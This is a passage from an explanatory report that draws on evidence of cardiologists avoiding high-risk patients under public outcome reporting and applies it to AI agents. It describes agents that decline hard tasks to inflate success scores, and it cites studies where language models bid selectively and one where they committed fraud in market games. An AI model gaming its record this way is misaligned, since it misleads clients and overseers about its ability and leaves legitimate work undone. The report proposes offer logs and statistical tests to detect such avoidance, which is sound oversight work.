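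Cavender and colleagues found no sign of avoidance in a larger study of treated patients, which covered 1.34 million procedures between 2009 and 2011. Predicted death rates were almost the same in states with public reporting (1.37%) and states without it (1.39%), and the actual death rate was lower in the reporting states. But neither this study nor the one by Moscucci and colleagues could show what share of heart attack patients had angioplasty or what happened to the rest.

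### Studies that include untreated patients

*Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes* (Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2012) started from all Medicare patients admitted with a heart attack. For 2010, it compared patients in New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania with patients in seven nearby states that had no public reporting, 30,745 patients in total. The news article *Public reporting reduces PCI rates in AMI patients* also reports how deaths differed by group.

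| Patients | Angioplasty, reporting states | Angioplasty, other states | Deaths in reporting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heart attacks | 37.7% | 42.7% | No significant difference |
| STEMI | 61.8% | 68.0% | Higher (odds ratio 1.35) |
| Shock or cardiac arrest | 41.5% | 46.7% | No significant difference |

Overall, 12.8% of patients in reporting states and 12.1% in other states died within 30 days, according to MDedge's *Use of PCI for MI Drops With Public Reporting of Patient Outcomes*. The difference was not significant, but that is only weak reassurance. Even if each missing angioplasty had raised a patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points, a large effect, five fewer procedures per 100 patients would have added only half a death per 100, too few for a study of this size to detect reliably. The increase among STEMI patients is worrying because angioplasty is known to save lives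 in that group, but it was one of several subgroups and the result was only just significant. Joynt and colleagues also could not tell whether cardiologists had avoided patients who would have benefited or had correctly withheld futile procedures.

They also compared Massachusetts with states that had no public reporting, before and after Massachusetts introduced it. Before, 40.6% of heart attack patients in Massachusetts had angioplasty, about the same as the 41.8% in the other states. Afterward, the rate was 41.1% in Massachusetts and 45.6% in the other states. Because the Massachusetts rate did not fall, the problem would not have been visible without the comparison. For patients with shock or cardiac arrest, the Massachusetts rate stayed at about 44% while the rate in the other states rose from 36.6% to 44.8%. In this group, the other states may just have been catching up.

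*Association between public reporting of outcomes with procedural management and mortality* (Waldo, McCabe and colleagues, 2015) compared heart attack patients of all ages in New York and Massachusetts, which reported outcomes publicly, with those in six states that did not (84,121 patients in total). The adjusted odds of angioplasty were 19% lower in the reporting states, and 42% lower for patients in shock or cardiac arrest. The odds of death in the reporting states were lower for patients who had the procedure (odds ratio 0.71), but higher for those who did not (1.30) and for all patients combined (1.21).

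Selection could produce the result for untreated patients even if angioplasty did no good, although Shahian and colleagues call that result "a compelling demonstration of the negative effect of risk aversion." When a cardiologist leaves a very sick patient untreated, the death rate falls in the treated group and rises in the untreated group. Only the overall death rate can show harm, and in this study it covered only deaths in the hospital. When patients stay longer, more of their deaths happen in the hospital, and in a similar set of states, shock patients stayed a median of 12 days in reporting states and 9 in the others. The 30-day rate that Joynt and colleagues used avoids this problem, so their finding of no clear difference deserves more weight.

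The figures on length of stay come from *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* (Singh, Mendirichaga and colleagues, 2019), which studied 13,043 hospital stays for cardiogenic shock. Doctors gave mechanical heart support, usually with a balloon pump or a bypass machine, to 31.9% of patients in reporting states and 35.4% in the others. In reporting states 45% of patients died in hospital, compared with 40% elsewhere, and the difference remained significant after adjustment (odds ratio 1.19). Among patients whose shock followed a heart attack, support was again less common in reporting states, but deaths did not differ significantly (odds ratio 1.01). The paper's main estimate, that reporting halved the odds of support, looks too large. Among patients matched for age, illness and other characteristics, the rates were 32.2% and 36.4%,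 so the odds were only about 17% lower in reporting states.

Treatment can also come late. In *Impact of the New York State Cardiac Surgery and Percutaneous Coronary Intervention Reporting System*, Apolito, Greenberg and colleagues (2008) studied a registry of 545 shock patients. They found that New Yorkers had about half the odds of getting angioplasty that patients elsewhere had. New Yorkers were about as likely to have bypass surgery, but they waited 101 hours for it, compared with 10 hours elsewhere. A long wait can select for patients who are more likely to survive, because those most likely to die may do so before the operation.

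In surveys, cardiologists report avoiding high-risk patients. Narins and colleagues surveyed those named in New York's reports for 1998 to 2000, and 79% of respondents said the reports influenced their decisions about such patients. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) cites a later survey in New York and Massachusetts, in which almost two-thirds of respondents said they had avoided angioplasty at least twice for fear of a bad published result.

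### What happened when New York stopped counting shock

In 2006, New York began leaving patients in cardiogenic shock out of its published death rates, at first as a trial and from 2008 permanently. If cardiologists had been avoiding these patients for fear of the ratings, they should have treated more of them after the change.

Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) describes a study by McCabe and colleagues of 45,977 patients with a heart attack and shock in New York and four other states. According to Zimmet, the share of New York patients who had angioplasty rose from 30.5% to 39.7%. After adjustment, treatment became 28% more likely in New York and 9% more likely in the other states. If New York's rate had also grown by 9%, it would have reached about 33%, so the change in reporting standards may explain about 6 points of the increase.

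The in-hospital death rate among these patients fell from 47.1% to 35.5%. The extra procedures can't explain the whole drop, because there were about 9 more angioplasties per 100 patients and nearly 12 fewer deaths. Death rates also fell in the other states, though more slowly. A change in diagnosis may have contributed. After the exclusion, shock patients more often had a catheter test of the right side of the heart, which can help show that a case qualifies. If hospitals also began to diagnose shock in milder cases, the death rate would have fallen without any improvement in care.

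New York's rate of invasive management for cardiogenic shock did not catch up with the rates in other states. *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York* (Bangalore, Guo and colleagues, 2016) matched 1,063 shock patients in New York with the same number in Michigan.

| Share having angioplasty | 2002–2005 | 2006–2007 | 2008–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 31.1% | 39.8% | 40.7% |
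| Michigan | 41.2% | 52.6% | 57.8% |
| Gap | 10.1 points | 12.8 points | 17.1 points |

The two studies agree on how much treatment rose in New York but not on how much it would have risen without the exclusion. Bangalore and colleagues found that the exclusion appears to have had no effect when New York is compared with Michigan, and their results were largely similar with New Jersey or California. McCabe and colleagues used statewide records and far more patients, which is a reason to prefer their estimate, but the exclusion's benefit remains uncertain.

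Cardiologists may have stayed cautious because the exemption was uncertain. It covers only "refractory" shock, which doesn't respond to initial treatment, and Singh and colleagues note that reviewers can later decide that a case doesn't qualify, which means the death counts.

The gap may also have causes unrelated to public reporting. In 2010, New York excluded some patients who were in a coma after cardiac arrest from its public reports. *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York* (Strom, McCabe and Waldo, 2017) covers 26,379 heart attack patients with cardiac arrest. Before the exclusion, New Yorkers were 21% less likely to have angioplasty than patients in the other states studied, and afterward they were still 18% less likely. The change in deaths did not differ significantly between New York and the other states. Either the exclusion was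 too narrow to reassure cardiologists, or they had other reasons for treating fewer of these patients.

### Named cardiologists in Britain

Britain is one of the few countries that publish death rates for named heart surgeons (Leivaditis and colleagues, 2026). In 2012 it began publishing results for named angioplasty doctors too. *The association between the public reporting of individual operator outcomes* (Jones and colleagues, 2019) examined 123,780 procedures in London between 2005 and 2015. After publication began, patients were older and had more complex illnesses, and more were in shock or had survived a cardiac arrest. Deaths within 30 days nevertheless fell by about 35% relative to the earlier trend.

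This is evidence against large-scale avoidance of high-risk patients, but it has the same weakness as the counts of high-risk bypass operations, because the study covers only people who had the procedure. Jones and colleagues caution that the lower rate of reported complications might reflect a change in doctors' decisions. Rashid (2022) found that the use of angioplasty after cardiac arrest varied widely among British hospitals and cardiologists, and that clinical factors did not explain the variation. This finding is consistent with selection of patients but doesn't link it to publication.

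If avoidance really is rarer in Britain, Kelham and colleagues suggest this may be because doctors in the public health service depend less on patients choosing them. The American studies described here use data from 2013 or earlier, so they may not reflect American practice today.

### Conditions that favor avoidance

The evidence that public reporting reduced angioplasty in high-risk patients is fairly strong, because studies of the whole patient group, surveys and at least one of the studies of the shock exclusion all support it. The evidence that reporting caused more deaths is weaker. No study changed the features of a reporting system one at a time, so the conditions below are inferences from the medical evidence. A scorer can check any scoring system for each of them.

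| Condition | What happened in angioplasty | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever gets the score can influence which cases they take | Cardiologists decide whom to treat | Can they decline, delay or hand off a case? |
| Declined cases don't affect the score | Registries cover only procedures | Does a refusal appear anywhere in the calculation? |
| Risk varies widely, and the decision-maker can see it beforehand | Death rates range from 0.6% to over 40% | How well can they predict failure before accepting? |
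| The score gives too little credit for difficult cases | 85% of surveyed New York cardiologists thought the risk models protected them inadequately | Does taking a typical hard case lower the expected score? |
| One failure can move the score a lot | Many cardiologists' patients are mostly low-risk | How far does the score fall after one more failure? |
| A bad score has serious consequences | A hospital with a poor rating may have to close its angioplasty unit | What does someone lose by falling below the threshold? |
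| Exemptions are uncertain at the time of the decision | A later review can reject a diagnosis of refractory shock | Do they know before accepting whether the case will count? |
| Refusals are hard to challenge | Many of the sickest patients die even with treatment | Can anyone tell a sound refusal from a self-serving one? |

Massachusetts is an example of how the first and sixth conditions can work together. Shahian and colleagues describe a study in which McCabe and colleagues looked at four hospitals that the state had identified as having unusually high death rates. After the state identified them, the predicted risk of their angioplasty patients fell by 18% relative to other hospitals. The fall was clear among patients without shock or STEMI, where doctors have more choice about whom to treat, but not among emergency patients, perhaps because there were too few cases.

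Agent B in the worked example meets the first four conditions but not the fifth, because one more failure would lower its score by only 0.13 points. For a cardiologist with 200 planned procedures and one expected death, a second death doubles the raw death rate. B's incentive to refuse hard tasks comes instead from the expected drop in its score, from 93.0% to 77.8%, if it took all 270 of the hard tasks it skipped.

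## Finding out whether AI agents can pick their tasks

The first step in building a track-record score is to trace a task from the client who wants it done to its entry in the record and list every point where it can drop out.

| How the task drops out | Who chooses | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| It goes to another agent, or the user keeps it | Developer, operator or user | At most a routing log, which the scorer may not have |
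| The agent does not bid | Agent, following its developer's instructions | None, unless the marketplace records who saw the listing |
| The agent declines | Agent | A refusal message or a "rejected" status |
| The agent asks questions until the client gives up | Agent and client together | An unfinished conversation or a "canceled" status |
| The agent hands the task to a person | Agent, or a rule its operator wrote | Usually an entry in the operator's log |
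| Work stops before the scored stage | Agent, client, or a limit on time or money | A partial log with no result |

Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents send one another tasks, records some of the choices agents make about tasks. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* documentation lists the statuses a task can have, including completed, failed, canceled and rejected. "Rejected" means the agent decided not to do the task, either at the start or later. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a client can list its tasks by status, so a scorer with access to the lists could count the rejections.

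The count would still miss a lot. An agent can reply to a request with an ordinary message without creating a task, so a refusal in that form has no status. A client may cancel because the agent asked too many questions or because the work was no longer needed, and both cases are recorded as "canceled". An agent can also reject a task after starting it, so one that expects to fail may be able to end with "rejected" instead of "failed". A score that divides completed tasks by the sum of completed and failed ones ignores all of these cases.

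Some exits remove hard tasks from the record without anyone intending it. Claude Code's requests for clarification could have this effect, since Anthropic found they were more than twice as common on the most complex tasks. If clients give up after the same share of questions on easy and hard tasks, hard tasks will drop out of the record at more than twice the rate of easy ones, even if every question was sensible.

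Other tasks never reach the agent. Under Agent2Agent, a developer publishes a card listing the agent's skills, which Google Cloud describes as behaviors "that the agent is likely to succeed at." A developer who lists only such skills steers away work the agent would fail. The router in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* sends low-value tasks to a small model and high-value ones to a large model, so separate records for the two models would cover different work. Users also stop giving an agent the kinds of bugs they've learned it can't fix.

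For each exit on the list, the scorer then needs to know whether someone is free to choose, has some ability to foresee failure, and has a reason to care about the score. Cardiologists who avoided high-risk patients met all three conditions.

### Freedom to choose

An agent that works inside one company usually receives its tasks from people or software and has no formal right to refuse them, though it may still be able to ask questions, hand a task over or stop. An agent in a marketplace has more freedom to choose its tasks, even if the rules require every agent to bid. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) required six language models to bid on programming tasks by stating a price and their chance of success. The system calculated each bid's value to the client, ignored bids with a negative value and gave the task to the model with the highest-value bid. A model could therefore avoid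 a task by asking for too much money or stating a low chance of success.

How much an agent uses its freedom to choose tasks depends heavily on its instructions. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models that control robots decline when they should. When the instructions included a few examples of declining, the rate rose substantially, to 90.5% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and 76.0% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The same model can therefore decline more often for one client than for another if their instructions differ.

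### Foresight and the contract experiment

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether language models can decline the right tasks. They offered each model contracts to write short Python programs. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The contracts came in sequences of nine, and the model could see the results of its earlier ones.

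To build the sequences, Barkan and colleagues took 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, adjusting the set slightly for two models released later. Nine contracts, each solvable or not, can form 512 sequences. The experiment used all of them, so exactly half of the contracts were solvable. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would make nothing on average, while one with perfect foresight would make 50 cents per contract.

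All the models were overconfident. Even after eight contracts, they predicted an average success rate above 50%, although they could do only half of the tasks. But most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. The usual measure of this ability is the probability that a model predicts a higher chance of success on a random task it can do than on a random task it cannot. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect foresight scores 1.

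Some models learned to decline more contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at about the same rate and made roughly zero profit. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 increased their profits the most, but they became only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, and Sonnet 3.5 did not improve at this at all.

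Profits can rise in this way because a model with weak foresight gets no benefit from that foresight while it accepts every contract. Suppose a model sorts 100 contracts into a promising half, with 30 solvable tasks and 20 unsolvable ones, and an unpromising half with the numbers reversed. If it accepts all 100, it wins $50 and loses $50. If it accepts only the promising half, it wins $30 and loses $20, for a profit of $10. Its foresight is 0.60 in both cases, but the success rate a scorer would record, which covers only accepted tasks, rises from 50% to 60%. Declining half of the contracts at random would change neither its expected profit nor its expected success rate.

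A small loss of confidence caused a large drop in acceptance. Barkan and colleagues found that each model's decisions closely fit a rule of accepting a contract when its own estimate of success was above a cutoff. The models were also risk-averse, so they accepted an even bet only when they estimated better than even odds of success. When a failure lowered their estimates a little, the estimates for many contracts fell below the cutoff.

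The experiment shows that models can be selective when told to be, but not that they would do this unprompted to protect a reputation. Barkan and colleagues prompted the models to maximize profit, to decline any contract they were not confident about, and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. The experiment also used only tasks that all the models had solved or all had failed, which probably made the solvable ones easier to recognize than in ordinary work. On the other hand, the researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that the models could not solve a task before estimating their chances. An agent in a marketplace may be able to try a task privately before bidding on it.

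In another experiment, with 499 longer programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new estimate of their chance of success after each action. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only four of the ten models predicted success significantly better at the end than at the start. Most of them therefore would not have been able to avoid failures reliably by quitting early.

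### Newer models

The most recent models in those experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their developers have since replaced. Studies from 2026 cover somewhat newer models. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 difficult programming tasks. Before work began on a task, a second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run it. Foresight was 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. With only 100 tasks, even the two better results are barely distinguishable from chance. Gemini's average estimate was 99%, but it succeeded on only 22% of the tasks.

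Estimates made partway through the work were not much more useful. Confidence fell on 97% of Claude's tasks and 71% of GPT's, but it fell about as much on tasks the agents completed as on tasks they failed. An agent that stopped whenever its confidence dropped would abandon many tasks it would have completed.

Fradkin and Krishnan found errors in the opposite direction on 93 easier tasks. They also ran a simulated auction in which each model faced a random maximum price between $0 and $1, with a $2 penalty for failure. A formula turned the model's stated chance of success, $p$, into the lowest price at which it would expect to break even:

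$$b = \frac{\text{cost} + 2(1-p)}{p}$$

The model won the task if this price was below the maximum.

| Model | Stated chance of success | Actual success | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% |
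| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 were equally successful at the tasks they did, but Gemini won about 16 times as many auctions. At a stated 93% chance of success, a model needs about 15 cents plus its costs to break even. At 63%, it needs about $1.17, which is more than any client in the simulation would pay. Low coverage can therefore result from an agent underestimating its chance of success, so a scorer should not assume that the agent is protecting its record.

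Only the two Claude models made better forecasts than a rule that predicted the model's average success rate for every task. Fradkin and Krishnan then gave each model a summary of its own record on the other tasks. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the true rate of 79.0%, but overall the forecasts still did slightly worse than the simple rule. Seeing its record helped a model estimate its overall success rate more than it helped the model predict which tasks it would fail.

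These results are consistent with each other if the models' estimates change too little with difficulty, making them too high on hard tasks and often too low on easy ones. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) found that three models using the command line lowered their estimates on the harder of two sets of tasks, but by less than their success rates fell. The large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. The two much smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points.

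A model may also contain more information about its chances of success than it states. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used the internal activity of three small models as they worked to predict success. Their methods consistently beat predictions based on the models' outputs. A developer with access to a model's internals could build such a predictor even if the model never used the information.

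What looks like foresight may partly be the agent recognizing a hard task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that a single measure over a mixed set of tasks combines true foresight with differences in difficulty. Foresight is most worrying for a scorer when it comes from hidden difficulty.

In the worked example, agent B's foresight within the 300 hard tasks is 0.81, which is better than anything Kaddour and colleagues measured. With foresight of 0.64, B would succeed on about 53% of the hard tasks in its promising half and score 92.3% instead of 93.0%. If it picked its 30 hard tasks at random, it would still score 91.8% because its task mix is easy. Weak foresight in current models therefore does little to protect a score that counts every success equally.

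### What simulated job markets show

The model in *Tempting the Agent* makes an agent's future income depend on both its score and the amount of evidence behind it, so a high score from a very short record may attract little demand. Zhang and colleagues also point out that taking more jobs can help an agent's reputation by producing more reviews. This gives an agent a reason to accept some risky work. B loses little by being selective, since it still has 730 results.

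Researchers have built several markets in which language models compete for work, though none was designed to detect this kind of avoidance. In Chiu and colleagues' market, agents choose in each round between bidding for jobs and training to improve a skill. The platform weights reputation at 60% and price at 40%. When a type of work suddenly became more valuable, agents prompted to reason strategically moved 12.5 percentage points of their bidding to it, but returned to their old specialty if competitors beat them.

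These agents won 14.3% of the market, compared with 9.7% for agents with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, but their average rating was lower, at 2.83 out of 5 against 2.97. They did not simply maximize their reputations, and seem to have pursued income instead. They also had little chance to protect a rating by avoiding hard jobs, because in the main experiments an agent's expected performance depended on its skill at a type of work, not on the particular job. Chiu and colleagues name reputation gaming as a risk but do not study it in depth.

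*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) set up a market in which 25 agents chose what to bid on from a pool of 234 real tasks of varying difficulty. The reward for a task was its usual cost, with a markup, divided by its usual success rate, so harder tasks paid more. If no agent bid on a task, it moved to a separate pool, where its reward rose until one took it.

Such a market could show whether agents avoid hard tasks, but Liu and colleagues do not report bids by difficulty. Their agents also had less to lose from failure than B does. A contractor received at least half of the agreed price whatever the quality of its work, and its reputation was based on how much of the price clients chose to pay. Trade between different model families fell sharply when agents could see which company's model they were dealing with, so an agent's record may depend on its trading partners as well as its ability.

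Evidence on how strategic agents are in general is mixed. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) had GPT-5.1 play experts who know more than their customers about what the customers need. The experts committed widespread fraud when the game was repeated, but neither side responded to incentives as the standard theory predicts. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studied markets that pair participants according to the preferences they report. Rules under which lying never helps worked even better with language models than with people, but the models exposed the weaknesses of rules that reward lying. A raw success rate is like the rules that reward lying, since an agent can gain by refusing work.

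No published study has yet shown deployed agents avoiding hard tasks to protect a score. The reasons to expect it are that agents have an incentive to do it, models have a modest ability to predict whether they will succeed, and they are willing to decline tasks when told to maximize profit.

### Whose strategy it is

An agent could pursue its score deliberately, but it would need to know that the score exists, recognize that refusing tasks can improve it, and have a goal that a better score serves. Designs such as *Incentive-Responsive Agents* partly meet these conditions by tying promotion and budgets to the score. The contract experiment suggests that an agent instructed to maximize its income could meet the rest.

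Training can produce the same refusals in an agent that has no information about the score. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a method that gives a model a fixed reward for stopping, which the developer can raise or lower to control how often the model stops. If success earns 1, failure earns 0 and stopping earns 0.6, the agent earns more on average by stopping whenever its chance of success is below 60%, so it would learn to drop its riskiest tasks.

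Ordinary training does not necessarily create this habit. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) argues that simple pass-or-fail rewards do not teach a model when to abstain. Its method, for agents that search for information, measures how often the model answers each training question correctly and bases the reward for abstaining on that rate. It also adjusts the reward when the model abstains too often or too rarely. This adjustment matters because training that penalizes errors can collapse when the model has the option to abstain, as *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) shows. Several other groups have reported what they call an "abstention trap".

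The developer has the clearest motive to pick tasks, because a good score brings in customers. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent may behave badly toward clients merely because its company trained it to maximize profits. A developer can also choose which skills to advertise, write the instructions on when to decline, and build the router, much as companies testing driverless cars choose which roads to use. The developer may also foresee failures much better than the agent can, because it can run the model on thousands of tasks and see where the model fails.

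B's score would be 93.0% under any of these explanations, but they call for different responses. If the agent refuses hard tasks deliberately to raise its score, hiding the score from it could remove its reason to refuse. Hiding the score would not change a habit learned in training, and it would have no effect on a developer who can see the score and controls the router. A rule about refusals therefore has to apply to the company that runs the agent and cover the tasks that the company diverts before the agent sees them.

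## Recording every task offered and testing for avoidance

A list of finished tasks cannot show whether an agent was selective. Agent B's record contains 700 routine tasks, 30 hard ones and 679 successes. Another agent of the same ability that received only those 730 offers, and accepted them all, would on average have the same record. To tell the two apart, a scorer needs to know about the 270 tasks B turned down, so logging has to begin when a task is offered rather than when it is finished.

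Transplant medicine keeps a log like this. When a donor kidney becomes available in the United States, a computer ranks the matching patients. The first patient's transplant center can accept or decline the kidney, often without telling the patient. If it declines, the offer moves to the next patient on the list. In *Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes*, Husain, King and colleagues (2019) used the national record of these offers to follow 280,041 patients. Centers had declined 84% of the transplanted kidneys at least once before one accepted, and a register of completed transplants would include none of those refusals.

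### What the log should contain

| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Offer | One identifier per task, the time, the agent and its version, the price and the deadline |
| Difficulty | A rating fixed before the agent sees the task |
| Response | Accepted, declined, asked a question or did not reply, with times |
| Reason | A code from a fixed list, plus the agent's own explanation |
| Result | Success, failure or abandoned |
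| Fate of a declined task | Who did it in the end and how it went, or that nobody did it |

The scorer should assign each task's identifier. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, the agent's server generates one for each new task, so a client that offers the same job to five agents can get five unrelated identifiers. Repeated offers would then make unpopular work look more common than it is. This effect can be large. In *Quantifying Center-level Aggressiveness in Transplanting Suboptimal, Deceased Donor Kidneys*, donors whose kidneys had spent more than 24 hours in cold storage were 15.0% of donors but accounted for 35.2% of offers.

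Some of those kidneys had probably spent so long in storage because so many centers had refused them. Similarly, people will tend to rate a task as harder if they know that three agents declined it or that B failed it. Rating each task before offering it avoids this, even if the rating is as crude as "routine" or "hard".

Reason codes are useful only if they are specific. According to Husain and colleagues, transplant centers cited organ or donor quality for 92.6% of kidney refusals, so that code explains very little. They cited it for 87.1% of refusals even among the best tenth of kidneys, and surgeons later transplanted every kidney in the study into someone lower on the list. Some of the refusals may still have been right, since a kidney that is wrong for one patient can suit another. A Brazilian study, *Analysis of outcomes and reasons for refusing organs*, uses much finer categories,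 including no free operating room, no bed, and a surgical team away at a conference. Codes for agents could similarly distinguish between a lack of capacity, a low price, missing access, an unclear request, a harmful request and an expected failure.

Existing formats cover part of this. HL7's *US Quality Core Implementation Guide*, a standard for health data, includes an example of a rejected task with a coded reason. Google Cloud's documentation for Agent2Agent lists a message and a time for each change of status, but no standard reasons or difficulty rating. A scorer could add both to a task's metadata. The times show whether an agent rejected a task at once or after an hour of work.

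An agent's stated reason for declining a task may be false. If B says it lacks the capacity for a hard task but accepts three routine ones in the same minute, the scorer has reason to doubt it. The scorer can also check what happened to the task later, though this check is limited. If A took over B's 270 declined tasks and kept its usual 70% success rate on hard work, it would complete 189 of them. That would show that many of the tasks were feasible, but B would have completed only 99. The log should also include tasks that nobody completed. The kidney data leave out discarded organs, so we can't use them to tell how often centers were right to refuse an organ that nobody used.

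### What the log proves without further assumptions

Nobody knows how B would have done on the 270 tasks, but it could not have completed fewer than none or more than all of them. Its success rate on all 1,000 therefore lies between 679 and 949 successes, or 67.9% and 94.9%. The economist Charles Manski developed this method of worst-case bounds for surveys and other data with missing outcomes. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives it by splitting the overall rate into a part that the data reveal and a part that they do not:

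$$p = s\,c + u\,(1-c)$$

Here $p$ is the success rate on everything offered, $s$ the success rate on the tasks the agent took, $c$ its coverage and $u$ its unknown success rate on the rest. Because $u$ must lie between 0 and 1,

$$s\,c \;\le\; p \;\le\; s\,c + (1-c)$$

The gap between the limits is $1-c$, the share of tasks without a result. For B it is 27 percentage points, and it would still be 27 points after 10,000 offers if B's behavior didn't change. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, explains that more data reduce random error but not this kind of uncertainty. Reducing this uncertainty requires better data, such as a record with fewer missing results.

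A scorer who publishes 93.0% as B's success rate on all the tasks offered assumes that B would succeed as often on the tasks it declined ($u$) as on those it took ($s$). Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Manski considers it rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment, and Molinari points out that the data cannot refute it. The assumption is false for B, because $u$ is 36.7%.

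The range narrows as B takes more of the hard tasks:

| Tasks B takes | Coverage | Score | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine only | 70% | 94.0% | 65.8% | 95.8% |
| Routine and 30 of the better hard tasks | 73% | 93.0% | 67.9% | 94.9% |
| Routine and all 150 better hard tasks | 85% | 89.8% | 76.3% | 91.3% |
| The same, plus 100 of the other hard tasks | 95% | 81.4% | 77.3% | 82.3% |
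| Everything | 100% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% |

At 73% coverage, the bounds don't determine whether B is better than A, because A's 88.2% falls inside B's range. To match A, B would need 203 successes on the 270 tasks it declined, or 75%. All of those tasks are hard, and B managed 70% on the hard tasks it picked, so it would have to do better on the hard tasks it declined than on the ones it took. Most scorers would find that implausible and rank A first, although a success rate based on 30 tasks could easily be off by 5 points.

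The main objection to worst-case bounds is that they are often too wide to use. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped introduce the idea in the 1950s and later dropped it for this reason. An agent with 30% coverage would have a range 70 points wide, which is close to useless for deciding anything. Manski replies that a wide range accurately reflects how little the data show, and that narrowing it requires assumptions that people may dispute. The bounds also fail for outcomes without a limit, such as the money an agent might have lost on a declined task, whereas a success rate always lies between 0 and 100%.

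### Publishing coverage with the score

A published score for B could read "93.0% on 730 of 1,000 tasks offered; between 67.9% and 94.9% on all of them". The range alone would omit useful information, which is a criticism *Instrumental Variables* (2014) makes of research that reports only bounds. For example, an agent that skipped 270 tasks at random could have the same range as B, but its score would be a much better guide to its performance on the tasks it skipped. Coverage by difficulty would distinguish the two agents. B took 100% of the routine tasks and 10% of the hard ones, while the other agent would have taken about 73% of each.

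Heart transplants show how much coverage can add to outcome figures. *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior* reviews a study by Choi and colleagues of how often American centers accepted a heart offered to the patient at the top of the list. After adjustment for donors, patients and geography, acceptance rates ranged from 12.3% to 61.5%. Each 10% increase in a center's acceptance rate went with a 27% lower death rate among its waiting patients, while results five years after transplant were no worse. A table of transplant outcomes would not have included this difference in deaths among waiting patients. The study shows an association, so other features of the centers with lower acceptance rates may explain some of the deaths.

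Coverage depends on what counts as an offer, and developers can exploit this. If B's developer advertises only routine skills, B may receive only the 700 routine tasks and report 94.0% with full coverage. A marketplace can limit this by counting every task in a category that the agent has entered, whatever its advertised skills. Open listings need a different rule, because no agent can do thousands of jobs at once, and counting every listing would put every agent's coverage close to zero. The scorer could count only listings that appeared while the agent had spare capacity, and record lost bids separately from decisions not to bid, because a lost bid leaves the result unknown without the agent having chosen to avoid the task.

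### A before-and-after test for avoidance

Coverage shows how much an agent declines but not why. If an agent declines hard tasks to protect its score, it should decline more of them once the score has consequences, for instance after a client announces that permissions will depend on the score. Agents whose scores have no consequences should not show the same increase.

The scorer first compares the mix of accepted tasks with the mix of offered tasks, since an agent's work can become easier simply when clients send it easier jobs. Like the heart attack patients in the study by Dranove and colleagues, the offered tasks are a group that those under suspicion did not select.

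Suppose B is offered 700 routine tasks and 300 hard ones both before and after the score starts to matter. Before, it takes all the routine tasks and 240 hard ones, so hard tasks are 25.5% of its accepted work. Afterward, it still takes all the routine tasks but only 30 hard ones, and the share falls to 4.1%. Over the same period, similar agents without a score go from 240 hard tasks to 210, and their share falls from 25.5% to 23.1%. B's share fell by about 21 points and theirs by about 2, so the score may explain about 19 points of B's drop. B's acceptance rate for hard tasks fell by 70 points and theirs by 10, a difference of 60.

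An effect that large would stand out with 300 hard offers per group in each period, because chance would typically move the 60-point estimate by only about 5 points. Detecting a 5-point effect reliably would take roughly 2,000 such offers per group in each period.

The test assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the score. Manski calls this assumption questionable in general, and it can easily fail for agents. The scored agents may have received a new model or new instructions in the month scoring began, so the log should record versions of both. Developers who know the start date in advance may also begin avoiding hard tasks before it, which would make the measured effect too small.

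Unlike a hospital, a company that runs its own agents can start identical copies of one agent, send them tasks at random, and tell only half of them that the results will affect their permissions. Any difference in refusals beyond chance must come from that information. This experiment would not detect selection by the developer, such as a habit learned in training or a router that diverts hard tasks, because both halves would share it.

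### Telling avoidance from innocent causes

| Pattern | Most likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of hard tasks jump when the score starts to matter, but only for scored agents | Avoidance | New versions, instructions or feedback on the same date |
| Refusals rise when the score is just above a threshold or a review is near | Avoidance | How the agent treats similar tasks at other times |
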